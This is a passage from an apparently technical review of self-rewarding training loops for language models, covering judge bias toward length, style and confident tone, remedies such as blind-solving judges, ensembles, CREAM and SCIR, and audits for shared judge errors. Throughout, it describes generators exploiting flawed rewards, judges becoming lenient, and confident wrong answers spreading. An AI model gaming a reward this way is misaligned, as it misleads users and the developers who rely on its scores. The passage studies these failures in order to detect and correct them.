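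The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the structured answer was chosen 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon was chosen 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. People liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers than they had in the training data, where other differences came with it. This fits the idea that the reward models gave jargon credit for qualities that usually accompany it. It doesn't explain the results for length or vagueness, because people's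 preferences for those were much the same in both settings. The reward models came closest to people's preferences on structure, because people liked the lists too.

### Length and formatting over several rounds

Iterated training gives a generator more chances to exploit such preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) trained reward models to favour bold text and lists, then compared ways of training a generator on their scores. Iterated DPO made both features much more common than a single round of DPO did, even though both methods used the same number of reward-model scores.

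In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues used a generator that had already been through DPO as its own judge, without a grading prompt. They based each answer's score on how much more likely the current generator was to write it than the previous generator was, which is the quantity $h(y)$ in the DPO formula. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring of 16 answers, as the chosen answer, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The judge favoured length even though the human-preference stage had used a dataset in which chosen and rejected answers were about equally long.

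Chen and colleagues penalized answers by a fixed amount per character, set so that chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same average length. After one round without the penalty, answers averaged 2,570 characters, and the model won 13.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons after correction for length. With the penalty, answers averaged 2,109 characters and the win rate was 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut the average to 876 characters but lowered the win rate to 14.4%. The method brought no further improvement after three rounds.

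### What corrections cost

A correction can stop a habit from growing even when the judge is right about quality, but it does so by rejecting good answers. To keep the share of answers with summaries at 50% in the opening example, the judge would have to accept only 25 of the 35 good answers that have a summary. The share of good answers would then stay at 60% instead of rising to 62%.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for the KL-penalised objective, with flattery as the habit. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over answers that show the habit and $m_0$ the average over the others. The habit grows when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Subtracting

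$$c = \lambda \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the score of every answer with the habit makes the two averages equal. Of all the generators in which the habit has not grown, the result is the one closest to the uncorrected generator.

Another approach is to preserve variety. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, had GPT-4o infer which features had decided each of 10,000 choices in a preference dataset, for example conciseness or vividness. In later rounds, they assigned features to new prompts so that the overall mix matched the original one, and turned them into instructions for the generator. These are the results after four rounds:

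| Method | Average length (characters) | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generator labels its own answers | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| Iterated DPO with an outside reward model | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| The same, with a length penalty on the reward | 1,689 | 12.2% |
| The same, with a length term in the DPO loss | 1,613 | 13.1% |
| Preserved mix of features | 1,187 | 15.2% |

The varied instructions seem to account for most of the effect on length, since answers averaged only 1,211 characters when the researchers assigned features at random. Preserving the original mix of features mattered more for the win rate, which was 11.6% with random features. The model trained with the method also got better at recognising which of two answers was more harmless or honest, while the models trained without it got worse. But the method can preserve only features listed in advance.

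Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead changed the activity of neurons inside the reward model. They looked for neurons whose activity closely tracked one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. When the reward model scored an answer, they held these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The scores should then depend less on differences in style.

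The intervention barely affected length. Gemma 2's answers grew from an average of 1,323 characters to 1,538 after DPO with the unmodified reward model, and to 1,511 with the modified one. The intervention almost completely prevented an increase in the number of paragraphs, but bold text still became much more common. A simple length penalty made answers shorter than they were before training, at 1,194 characters, and exclamation marks became more frequent than without the penalty. With a second reward model, in which the researchers fixed far fewer neurons, the intervention made almost no difference to any of the five features.

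Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the extra pairs made them penalise these features too much.

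Suppressing one habit can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty, which shortened its answers from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained the model without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. This may be because a length penalty discourages caveats, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

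Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. To tell these apart, a test has to include answers from a generator optimised against the corrected reward model, and measure other biases as well as the targeted one. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

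### When is the growth a fault?

A growing habit is not necessarily a problem. If writing a summary helps the generator get the main point right, the spread of summaries is part of learning to answer better. If the generator instead picked up summaries and accuracy from the same careful writers, more summaries won't make its answers more accurate, but they may do no harm. We can tell these cases apart by changing only the habit and seeing whether the answer gets better or worse. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar criterion, calling a feature spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed.

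Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to favour longer or shorter answers, as long as extra words never make it prefer a wrong answer to a right one. They test this with maths solutions, which can be made longer without changing whether they are correct.

Some habits do harm even as answers improve on average. Suppose the habit in the opening example is a confident tone instead of a summary. After five rounds, the share of bad answers has fallen from 40% to 33%, but the share of all answers that are both bad and confident has risen from 15% to 25%. If readers trust confident answers more, they may be misled more often. A judge that scores each answer only as good or bad would record steady improvement.

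A habit can also spread to places where nobody wanted it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which OpenAI traced to the reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem. The account doesn't establish whether the reward favoured the words or the playfulness that came with them.

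The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. During training, though, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Developers then reused some of the models' answers as training examples, which could pass the habit to later models. OpenAI considered a single mention harmless, but the habit became obvious as it spread. The company removed the reward behind the habit and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit there.

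## Which changes to the loop keep the judge's errors separate?

Corrections for length or style deal only with habits that someone has already noticed. Changing the loop might also prevent unnoticed mistakes, because it can remove some of the ways the generator's mistakes affect the judge's verdicts. For instance, the judge may be swayed by the answer it is reading, or it may share the generator's weights.

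Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic, rewarding answers that matched the majority of its attempts, and used the answer key to test how much correcting mistaken rewards could help. Without corrections, accuracy reached 57.6%. Correcting 30% of the rewards for wrong answers raised it to 75.4%, about the same as correcting every case in which a right answer had gone unrewarded (74.8%). Correcting all the rewards for wrong answers raised it to 96.0%. A change that makes the judge reward fewer wrong answers may therefore be worthwhile even if it also makes the judge reject some right ones.

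### Making the judge answer first

Reading a plausible solution may be enough to lead a judge to the same result. Zhou first tried to prevent this with instructions. The ordinary judging prompt already told the model to solve the problem independently, and a stricter version told it to do so before scoring and to reject answers when unsure. With the stricter prompt, the Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's wrong answers.

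Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before making any comparison, and let it accept the generator's answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the generator's solution throughout. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and a Llama-3.1-8B judge under the same rule accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

A blind-solving judge solves each question without seeing the generator's answer. On the full set of 1,319 test questions, this judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers written before training and 1.0% of those written after it. It accepted 97% of the right answers.

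Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's independence from the generator's answer, but the commit-first rule also rejects every answer that doesn't match the judge's own. Under the stricter prompt, the judge could work out one answer and still approve another. Room to reason may also matter, since in a later set of runs the blind-solving judge had reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had a limit of 256.

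Zhou also used the blind-solving verdicts as the training reward. Over two rounds and three runs, the blind-solving judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same test questions rose from 65% to 89%. The new reward stopped this inflation but left the generator's accuracy about the same. Even using the answer key as the reward had barely raised accuracy in this setting.

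The result held with Gemma-3-12B as the generator and Qwen3-4B as the blind-solving judge. In all three runs, the judge accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers, and accuracy again did not clearly improve.

### How much protection does this give?

A judge that requires a match accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is the same wrong answer. It must therefore have got the question wrong itself, which gives Zhou's bound:

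$$\text{false-positive rate} \;\le\; 1 - \text{(judge's accuracy on the questions the generator got wrong)} \;=\; \frac{e_{GJ}}{e_G}.$$

As before, $e_G$ is the share of questions that the generator gets wrong, and $e_{GJ}$ is the share that both models get wrong. Calculating the bound from the judge's solo accuracy requires assuming that seeing the generator's answer doesn't change the judge's own. The judge solved 93% of the problems alone, so Zhou puts the upper bound at 7%. The stricter prompt's 71.9% is about ten times that, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently and then comparing answers.

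The 7% ceiling also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the questions the generator gets wrong as on the rest. If all the judge's errors fall on those questions, the ceiling rises to $e_J/e_G$, or to 100% if that ratio is above 1. The table shows how much this matters for a judge with 93% accuracy.

| Generator's accuracy | Ceiling if errors are independent | Ceiling if errors overlap as much as possible |
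|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 9% |
| 80% | 7% | 35% |
| 93% | 7% | 100% |

Zhou's main experiment corresponds to the first row, where the upper bound is low even if the generator's and judge's errors overlap as much as possible. Qwen3-4B was both generator and judge, but its reasoning was suppressed when generating, so in effect a strong solver graded a weak one. In the last row, the generator and judge are equally accurate, and the bound guarantees nothing if they fail on the same questions.

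Suppose one model both generates and judges answers under the same conditions, and on some question it gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. A blind-solving judge then accepts each answer as often as the model gives it, so the wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Training on this reward makes the wrong answer more common, as in the sharpening formulas. The same kind of reward barely raised accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

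The method also needs answers that software can match, such as numbers, because two correct essays or programs may have little text in common. For programming problems, Zhou had the judge sketch its own algorithm before judging the candidate program, so the bound no longer applied. With 16 programs to choose from, this cut the gap between approval and true success from 38 points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap grew from 59 points to 64 because most of its own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch gave similar results.

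### Rewards from several generators

If no single model is a reliable solver, the reward can come from several. Tan and colleagues train two or more copies of a model at once and base the reward on all their answers. The copies start identical but diverge because each trains on different questions. After training, the researchers merge the copies' weights into one model, which takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

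For each question, the method pools the copies' answers and finds the most common one. A hard reward gives 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. A soft reward gives each answer its share of the pool. The method blends the two:

$$r = w\,r_{\text{hard}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{soft}}.$$

The weight $w$ measures how confident the ensemble is in its most common answer. It depends on how often each copy gives that answer and on the probabilities the copies assign to their own text.

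For example, suppose one copy answers "12" seven times and "15" once, while another answers "12" three times and "15" five times. The pool contains ten 12s and six 15s. If $w$ is 0.625, each "12" receives a reward of about 0.86 and each "15" about 0.14. A majority vote within the first copy would have given them 1 and 0. If 15 is correct, the blended reward still favours the wrong answer, but by less than the majority vote would.

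The method also selects which answers to train on. When the ensemble is unsure, the method leaves out some majority answers and keeps more minority ones. On questions where the majority was wrong, this selection reduced reward noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, but the rewards were still off by an average of half a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

On competition-style maths, the ensemble method reached an average accuracy of 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best other self-rewarding method and 38.9% for training with correct answers. Tan and colleagues report the 2.2-percentage-point gain over the other self-rewarding method as 6.2%, which is a relative figure. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the gain was only 0.3 points.

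The arithmetic experiments show more clearly where the gain came from. Majority voting within one model gave 57.4% accuracy, and voting across four copies gave 67.6%. Blending and selection raised this to 71.5%. Training with correct answers reached 93.2%, so most of the gap between it and single-model voting remained.

The copies also start from the same model, so they can share any mistake it learned in pretraining. Their differences became less useful late in training. In the competition maths runs, the ensemble's vote was more accurate than the average copy by 0.5 points at the start, 4.9 points 40% of the way through, and 2.1 points at the end. Using eight copies instead of two, with the same total number of answers, did not improve accuracy.

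### Softening labels when successive judges disagree

An earlier version of the model can also serve as a second judge. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares how two successive versions rank the same answers. Its judge is the generator's own DPO score ($h(y)$ in the DPO formula), measured against the original model. Small models tend to judge poorly when given a grading prompt, and this score doesn't need one.

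In each round, the current model writes five answers to each prompt, and both the current and the previous model rank them. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two models order eight pairs the same way and two differently, the agreement rate is 0.8. CREAM averages this rate over all prompts to get a single number, $C$, and then trains on every preference pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{chosen over rejected}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{rejected over chosen}).$$

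Ordinary DPO always rewards the model for becoming more confident in the label. With $C = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of being better. With $C = 0.5$, the model learns to have no preference. Because $C$ is an average over all prompts, it softens every label in a round by the same amount, whether or not the label is reliable.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with known answers, including science questions and school maths. The table shows average accuracy before self-judging and after two rounds. The outside judge was a separate reward model that also had access to correct answers.

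| Model | Before | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 2 | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

With Llama 2, CREAM prevented a collapse but gained only about a point. Replacing $C$ with a hand-tuned value gave almost the same result, 50.0%, so most of the protection came from softening the labels rather than measuring agreement. With Llama 3, the hand-tuned value gave 81.3%, so measuring agreement helped more than it did with Llama 2.

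Agreement between versions rose much more than accuracy. By the second round, successive CREAM models ordered 92% of pairs the same way, compared with 46% under ordinary self-rewarding. But the models picked the better answer in no more than 70% of test pairs. If both figures held for the same pairs, the two models would disagree on 8% and the current model would be wrong on at least 30%, so both models would be wrong on at least 22%.

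Agreement between successive versions can also rise just because the model changes less, since a model that learned nothing in a round would agree perfectly with its predecessor.

### Making two signals in one model agree

Self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR) compares two kinds of verdict from the same model. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that a self-rewarding model can judge by answering a grading prompt or through its DPO score. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two verdicts conflicted on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

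SCIR adds a loss that pulls each of its two verdicts towards the other when the other is at least 70% confident. Another term encourages confident verdicts, since two verdicts that were always undecided would also agree. DPO then uses only the pairs on which the verdicts agree, and SCIR refreshes the labels at every training step instead of once per round. The grading verdict is an average over two prompts and both orders of the answers.

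Three rounds of training with an agreement loss and filtering of pairs raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%, and training with an outside reward model raised it to 15.9%. The loss and the filtering each helped somewhat. In the third round, the win rate rose from 18.5% to 24.9% with both, to 22.7% without the loss, and to 22.4% without the filtering.

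These win rates come from GPT-4's preferences. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K, which have answer keys, barely changed. Agreement between the two signals did not by itself control length. Average answer length doubled, from 953 to 1,941 characters, with a length correction only in the third round. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correction began a round earlier, and answers grew by 37%, compared with 85% under ordinary self-rewarding.

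### Why agreement can preserve a bias

Filtering out conflicting verdicts removes many random errors, because those errors tend to make verdicts conflict. A shared bias makes both verdicts wrong in the same way, so the wrong label passes the filter.

Suppose each pair gets two verdicts, each right 70% of the time, and a filter keeps only the pairs on which they agree. A shared preference for long answers makes both verdicts wrong on 20% of pairs, and on the rest each errs independently 12.5% of the time. The filter keeps 82.5% of pairs, and 74% of the kept labels are right, compared with 84% if all the errors had been independent. Filtering reduces the share of wrong labels from 30% to 26%, but the proportion of them caused by the length preference rises from two-thirds to 94%.

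The filter still removes harmful noise, but nearly all the remaining errors push the generator in the same direction. A developer who sees agreement rise from 50% to 90% can't tell from that figure how much bias is left.

A judge from outside the loop can catch some of the errors that successive versions of a model share. CREAM tried measuring agreement with an outside judge instead of with the previous model. After one round, this raised Llama 2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% but made almost no difference for Llama 3.

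### Pairs from different versions of the generator

Other methods change the answers the judge compares. As a generator improves, its best and worst answers become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size during ordinary self-rewarding training of Llama-3.1-8B.

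This weakens DPO because each update depends on the difference between two gradients:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-P)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $P$ is the probability, according to the model, that the chosen answer is better. If the answers are nearly the same, so are their gradients, and the update is close to zero.

Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the answers apart by taking them from different versions of the model:

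1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all 14, which often comes from the original model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model scores one of these above the chosen answer, the new answer replaces it. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

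After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 19.7% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which took similar computing power. Corrected for length, the win rates were 27.9% and 19.9%. Accuracy also improved on tests with answer keys, rising from 53.0% to 56.3% on GSM8K and from 50.5% to 54.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 55.0% and 51.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the benefit came from taking the rejected answers from the original model, since the length-corrected win rate was still 25.7% after four rounds without the future model.

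The current model still scores every answer, so the method doesn't correct the judge's errors. When the researchers replaced self-judging with a stronger outside judge, both this method and ordinary self-rewarding improved.

Taking the two answers from different versions of the model can also favour a habit that the judge ignores. Suppose 30% of the original model's answers contain a list, compared with 60% of the future model's. If every chosen answer comes from the future model and every rejected one from the original, only the chosen answer has a list in 42% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has one in 12%. The answer with the list is therefore the chosen one in 78% of the pairs where only one answer has a list. If both answers came from the same model, that figure would be 50%.

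The pairs therefore train the generator to go further in whatever direction it has already moved. Roe and colleagues used a similar setup and found that traits grew when training continued from the latest model. Temporal Self-Rewarding also continues from the latest model but does not track such traits. It mixes versions less completely than this example does, so the effect would probably be weaker.

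### Stabilising a judge that shares the generator's weights

To stop the self-judging model in Soft-SVeRL from becoming more lenient, Dash and colleagues added four safeguards:

- **Repeated verdicts.** The model judges each checklist item several times, which reduces random errors.
- **Labelled examples.** The model also trains as a judge on answers with known verdicts.
- **Replayed answers.** The generator's recent answers become training examples for the judge if at least 75% of the verdicts on an item are yes, or at most 37.5% are. The model skips items in between.
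- **A penalty for saying yes.** If an answer fails the checklist overall, the loss discourages yes verdicts on its items.

The labelled examples come from outside the loop and give the judge a fixed standard. The replayed answers expose the judge to the kind of text it has to grade, but the judge labels them itself. If it confidently misreads an instruction, its mistake becomes a training label. The penalty can miss the same mistake because it doesn't apply to answers that the judge passes on every item.

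The model started at 73.9% on IFEval. After 100 training steps with labelled examples, three verdicts per item and a strong penalty, it scored 74.8%. A weaker penalty raised this to 75.6%, because a penalty that is too strong can also suppress deserved approvals. Adding replayed answers raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts per item raised it to 77.0%.

These runs were much shorter than the 400-step run that collapsed, so it isn't clear whether the safeguards prevent the collapse or only delay it. Runs with separate judges scored much higher, at 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps. Training with exact checks of the instructions reached 88.9%.

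Updating the judge alongside the generator therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will keep up. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards. They write that generators and judges that adapt to each other often end up "converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". This claim is part of a general hypothesis about why models exploit rewards, and they don't test it with an experiment of their own.

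Reward models improved across updates in Mutual-Taught and in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but those updates used the original reward model or new outside labels. An update based only on the loop's own verdicts has neither, so it can make the judge more confident about a mistake it shares with the generator.

The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Link it cuts | Evidence | What it leaves |
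|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's commit-first and blind-solving judges | The generator's answer influencing the verdict | Wrong answers accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%; none accepted when blind solving was the reward | Wrong answers that both models give; tasks without matchable answers |
| Tan and colleagues' ensemble | Reliance on one model's confidence | 37.5% accuracy, against 35.3% for the best other self-rewarding method | Mistakes from the shared starting model |
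| CREAM | Overconfident training on unstable labels | Llama 2 scored 50.5%, against 40.1% with ordinary self-rewarding | Mistakes that successive versions repeat |
| SCIR | Training on labels that the model's two signals dispute | Win rate of 24.9%, against 10.7% | Biases that both signals share |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | Chosen and rejected answers becoming alike | Win rate of 29.4%, against 19.7% | All of the judge's errors; habits that grow between versions |
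| Dash and colleagues' safeguards | Earning reward by judging more leniently | 77.0% on IFEval after 100 steps, up from 73.9% | Confident mistakes; a large gap to separate judges |

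## Can a growing shared error be detected without correct answers?

A training loop records the share of answers its judge approves, but this share rises both when answers improve and when shared errors spread. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 40% of the time. The approval rate is then 74%. If it rises to 84.5% after another round, the generator's accuracy may have risen to 70%, if the judge hasn't changed, or it may still be 40%, with the judge now approving 77.5% of wrong answers.

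Adding judges doesn't remove the ambiguity because, as Afrin and Shihab proved, scores alone don't reveal an error that all the judges share. Detecting such an error requires information from outside the scores, such as known answers or a known logical relation between claims.

### A hidden set of known answers

The most reliable check is a set of questions whose answers the developer knows and keeps out of judging and training, like the answer key in Zhou's experiments. After each round, the generator answers the questions, the judge grades the answers as usual, and a program compares the verdicts with the key. Developers weaken the check if they use the results to choose between versions of the model, because they then favor models that happen to do well on those questions.

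The gap between approval and accuracy measures how far the judge overstates the generator's performance. But the gap can shrink just because the generator makes fewer mistakes, and it is zero if the judge rejects as many right answers as it approves wrong ones. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers the judge approves, has neither problem, so developers should track it too. They also need the judge's discrimination, which is the share of right answers it approves minus the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate rises and discrimination doesn't change, the judge has become more lenient towards all answers. If discrimination falls, the judge's verdicts have become less informative.

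The precision of the false-positive rate depends on the number of wrong answers in the audit, $n$. For a measured rate $\hat f$, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n}}.$$

| Quantity | 100 wrong answers | 1,000 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 50% | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| Rate of 65% | ±9.3 points | ±3.0 points |
| Rate of 90% | ±5.9 points | ±1.9 points |
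| Change between two rounds, both near 50% | ±13.9 points | ±4.4 points |

The last row assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. With 100 wrong answers per round, a single rise of 5 points can't be distinguished from noise, but three such rises in a row would be just large enough to detect relative to the starting level. Comparing each round with the start of training is therefore better than comparing it with the previous round.

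Zhou's smaller audit used 128 questions, of which the generator initially got about 89 wrong. The full test set of 1,319 questions gave about 1,040 wrong answers. Either sample was large enough to detect a rise from 65% to around 90%. Audits of accurate generators must be much larger, because a generator that is right 95% of the time makes only about 100 mistakes in 2,000 questions.

Zhou also proposes calculating a warning score before training by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the generator's error rate. The result is the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved. The score ranks very different settings fairly well but is less reliable for similar models. Among four sizes of Qwen3, the 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, 0.30, but ended up with the second-largest gap.

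### Why old labels go out of date

A small labelled set can also correct the approval rate on a much larger unlabelled one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening. If the judge approves a share $p$ of all answers, a share $t$ of right ones and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the generator's accuracy is

$$a = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

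With $p = 0.6$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, accuracy is 50%. If the developer estimated $t$ and $f$ from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval is about ±9 points, however large the unlabelled set is. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the same correction to a comparison of two conditions, with 48 checked answers for each. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, and the interval for the corrected difference included zero.

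The formula still works if the share of right answers changes, but not if $t$ or $f$ does, and training can change both. Before training, Zhou's judge approved about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With these rates and the 93.8% approval rate after training, the formula would put accuracy at about 92%, but it was actually about 20%.

Fresh labels in every round fix this, but the correction becomes less precise as the judge gets worse. By the end of one of Zhou's runs, $t - f$ had fallen to 0.06, and dividing by 0.06 multiplies any sampling error by about 17. At that point, it is better to measure accuracy directly.

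### Alarms based on logic

A developer can sometimes prove without any labels that at least one judge is doing badly. If two judges give different verdicts on the same answer, they can't both be right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole tests. The developer sets a minimum standard, and a program goes through every possible composition of the answer key. It raises an alarm if none of them would allow all the judges to meet the standard.

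The paper's example has two graders, GPT-4 and the authors of a benchmark called MT-Bench. They compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing answer A, answer B or a tie:

| Grader | A better | B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose each grader must get more than two-thirds of each category right. GPT-4 chose A only four times, so A can be better in at most five pairs. GPT-4 called only three ties, so there can be at most four. The authors chose B ten times, so B can be better in at most 14. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 pairs, so at least one grader must have fallen short.

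Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm already sounds at a standard of 50%, and the follow-up, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), says that any standard above 46% triggers it. The published counts contradict both claims. An answer key with 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties is compatible with all the grades, and under that key both graders get at least two-thirds of every category right, so a correctly calculated alarm set at 50% would not have sounded. Yet GPT-4 had recognised only one of the seven ties identified by the majority vote of human experts.

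*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) tested an earlier version of the alarm, for judges that only accept or reject, on Claude, Mistral and GPT-4 as they graded another model's answers to arithmetic problems. This version also did not go off, because all three judges could have met the standard for some possible numbers of correct answers.

If the judges agree completely, comparing their verdicts can't show that any of them is wrong, since they could all be right. This is a serious weakness in a training loop, because as the generator learns mistakes that every judge accepts, the judges disagree less and the comparison becomes less likely to reveal errors.

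### Contradictions that two models share

A judge's agreement with itself across related questions can also reveal errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

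$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.3, the first term is 4% and the second is 4.8%, so both models accept the same 8.8% of false claims. Halving the correlation lowers the total to 6.4%, while halving both error rates lowers it to 3.7%.

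This explains why choosing models from different families helped so little. Doing so lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, with one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With another method, false agreement rose slightly even though the correlation fell.

Calculating either term requires knowing which claims are false. To find shared errors without labels, Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". One of the two must be false, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

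But two models can also both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their verdicts are then consistent and look exactly like those of two models that are right. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on the two claims would turn the shared mistake into a shared success without changing any verdict. More unlabelled verdicts therefore can't raise the guaranteed minimum without assumptions about which claims are true.

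On three datasets of longer texts, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11%. Gorbett and colleagues calculated these figures from the models' yes-or-no answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. The check found much less when they read judgements from the models' internal activity, using simple classifiers trained to give consistent answers. In the worst case, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, it caught 5% of false agreements, while 73% were consistent mistakes by both models.

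Training a judge to be consistent could therefore make this check less useful, because contradictions would become rarer and the check would miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Several of the self-rewarding methods described earlier train for some kind of consistency, so a fall in contradictions during those loops would be weak evidence that shared errors had fallen too.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify which of the jointly accepted claims were false. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity gave a false claim a higher suspicion score than a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets it had not trained on, this fell to 64% to 66%. A score based on how close the models were to reversing their judgements achieved 71% to 77%, and needed no labels beyond those used to read the judgements. Using both models' activity worked no better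 than using one model's, so the classifier was probably detecting signs of error in general rather than signs specific to shared errors.

All of these tests used fixed claims from existing datasets. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges answers written by another. They did not study training.

### Is the answer swaying the judge?

Zhou's limit on the false-positive rate of an independent solver can also be used to test whether a judge is swayed. If a judge accepts more wrong answers than its own error rate on those questions allows, it isn't solving the problems independently and comparing answers. The judge with the stricter prompt failed this test, with a false-positive rate of 71.9% against a limit of about 7%.

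The size of the excess, $\Delta$, also gives a minimum of $2\Delta^2$ nats for the information that passes from the generator's answer into the judge's supposedly independent solution. Here $\Delta$ is 0.649, so the minimum is 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits. This assumes that the judge writes a solution and compares it with the generator's answer, as the prompt instructs.

A judge that passes the test may still be swayed. If it can solve only 30% of the problems, it could accept 70% of wrong answers without exceeding the limit. The test also needs an answer key, both to identify the wrong answers and to measure how well the judge solves those problems.

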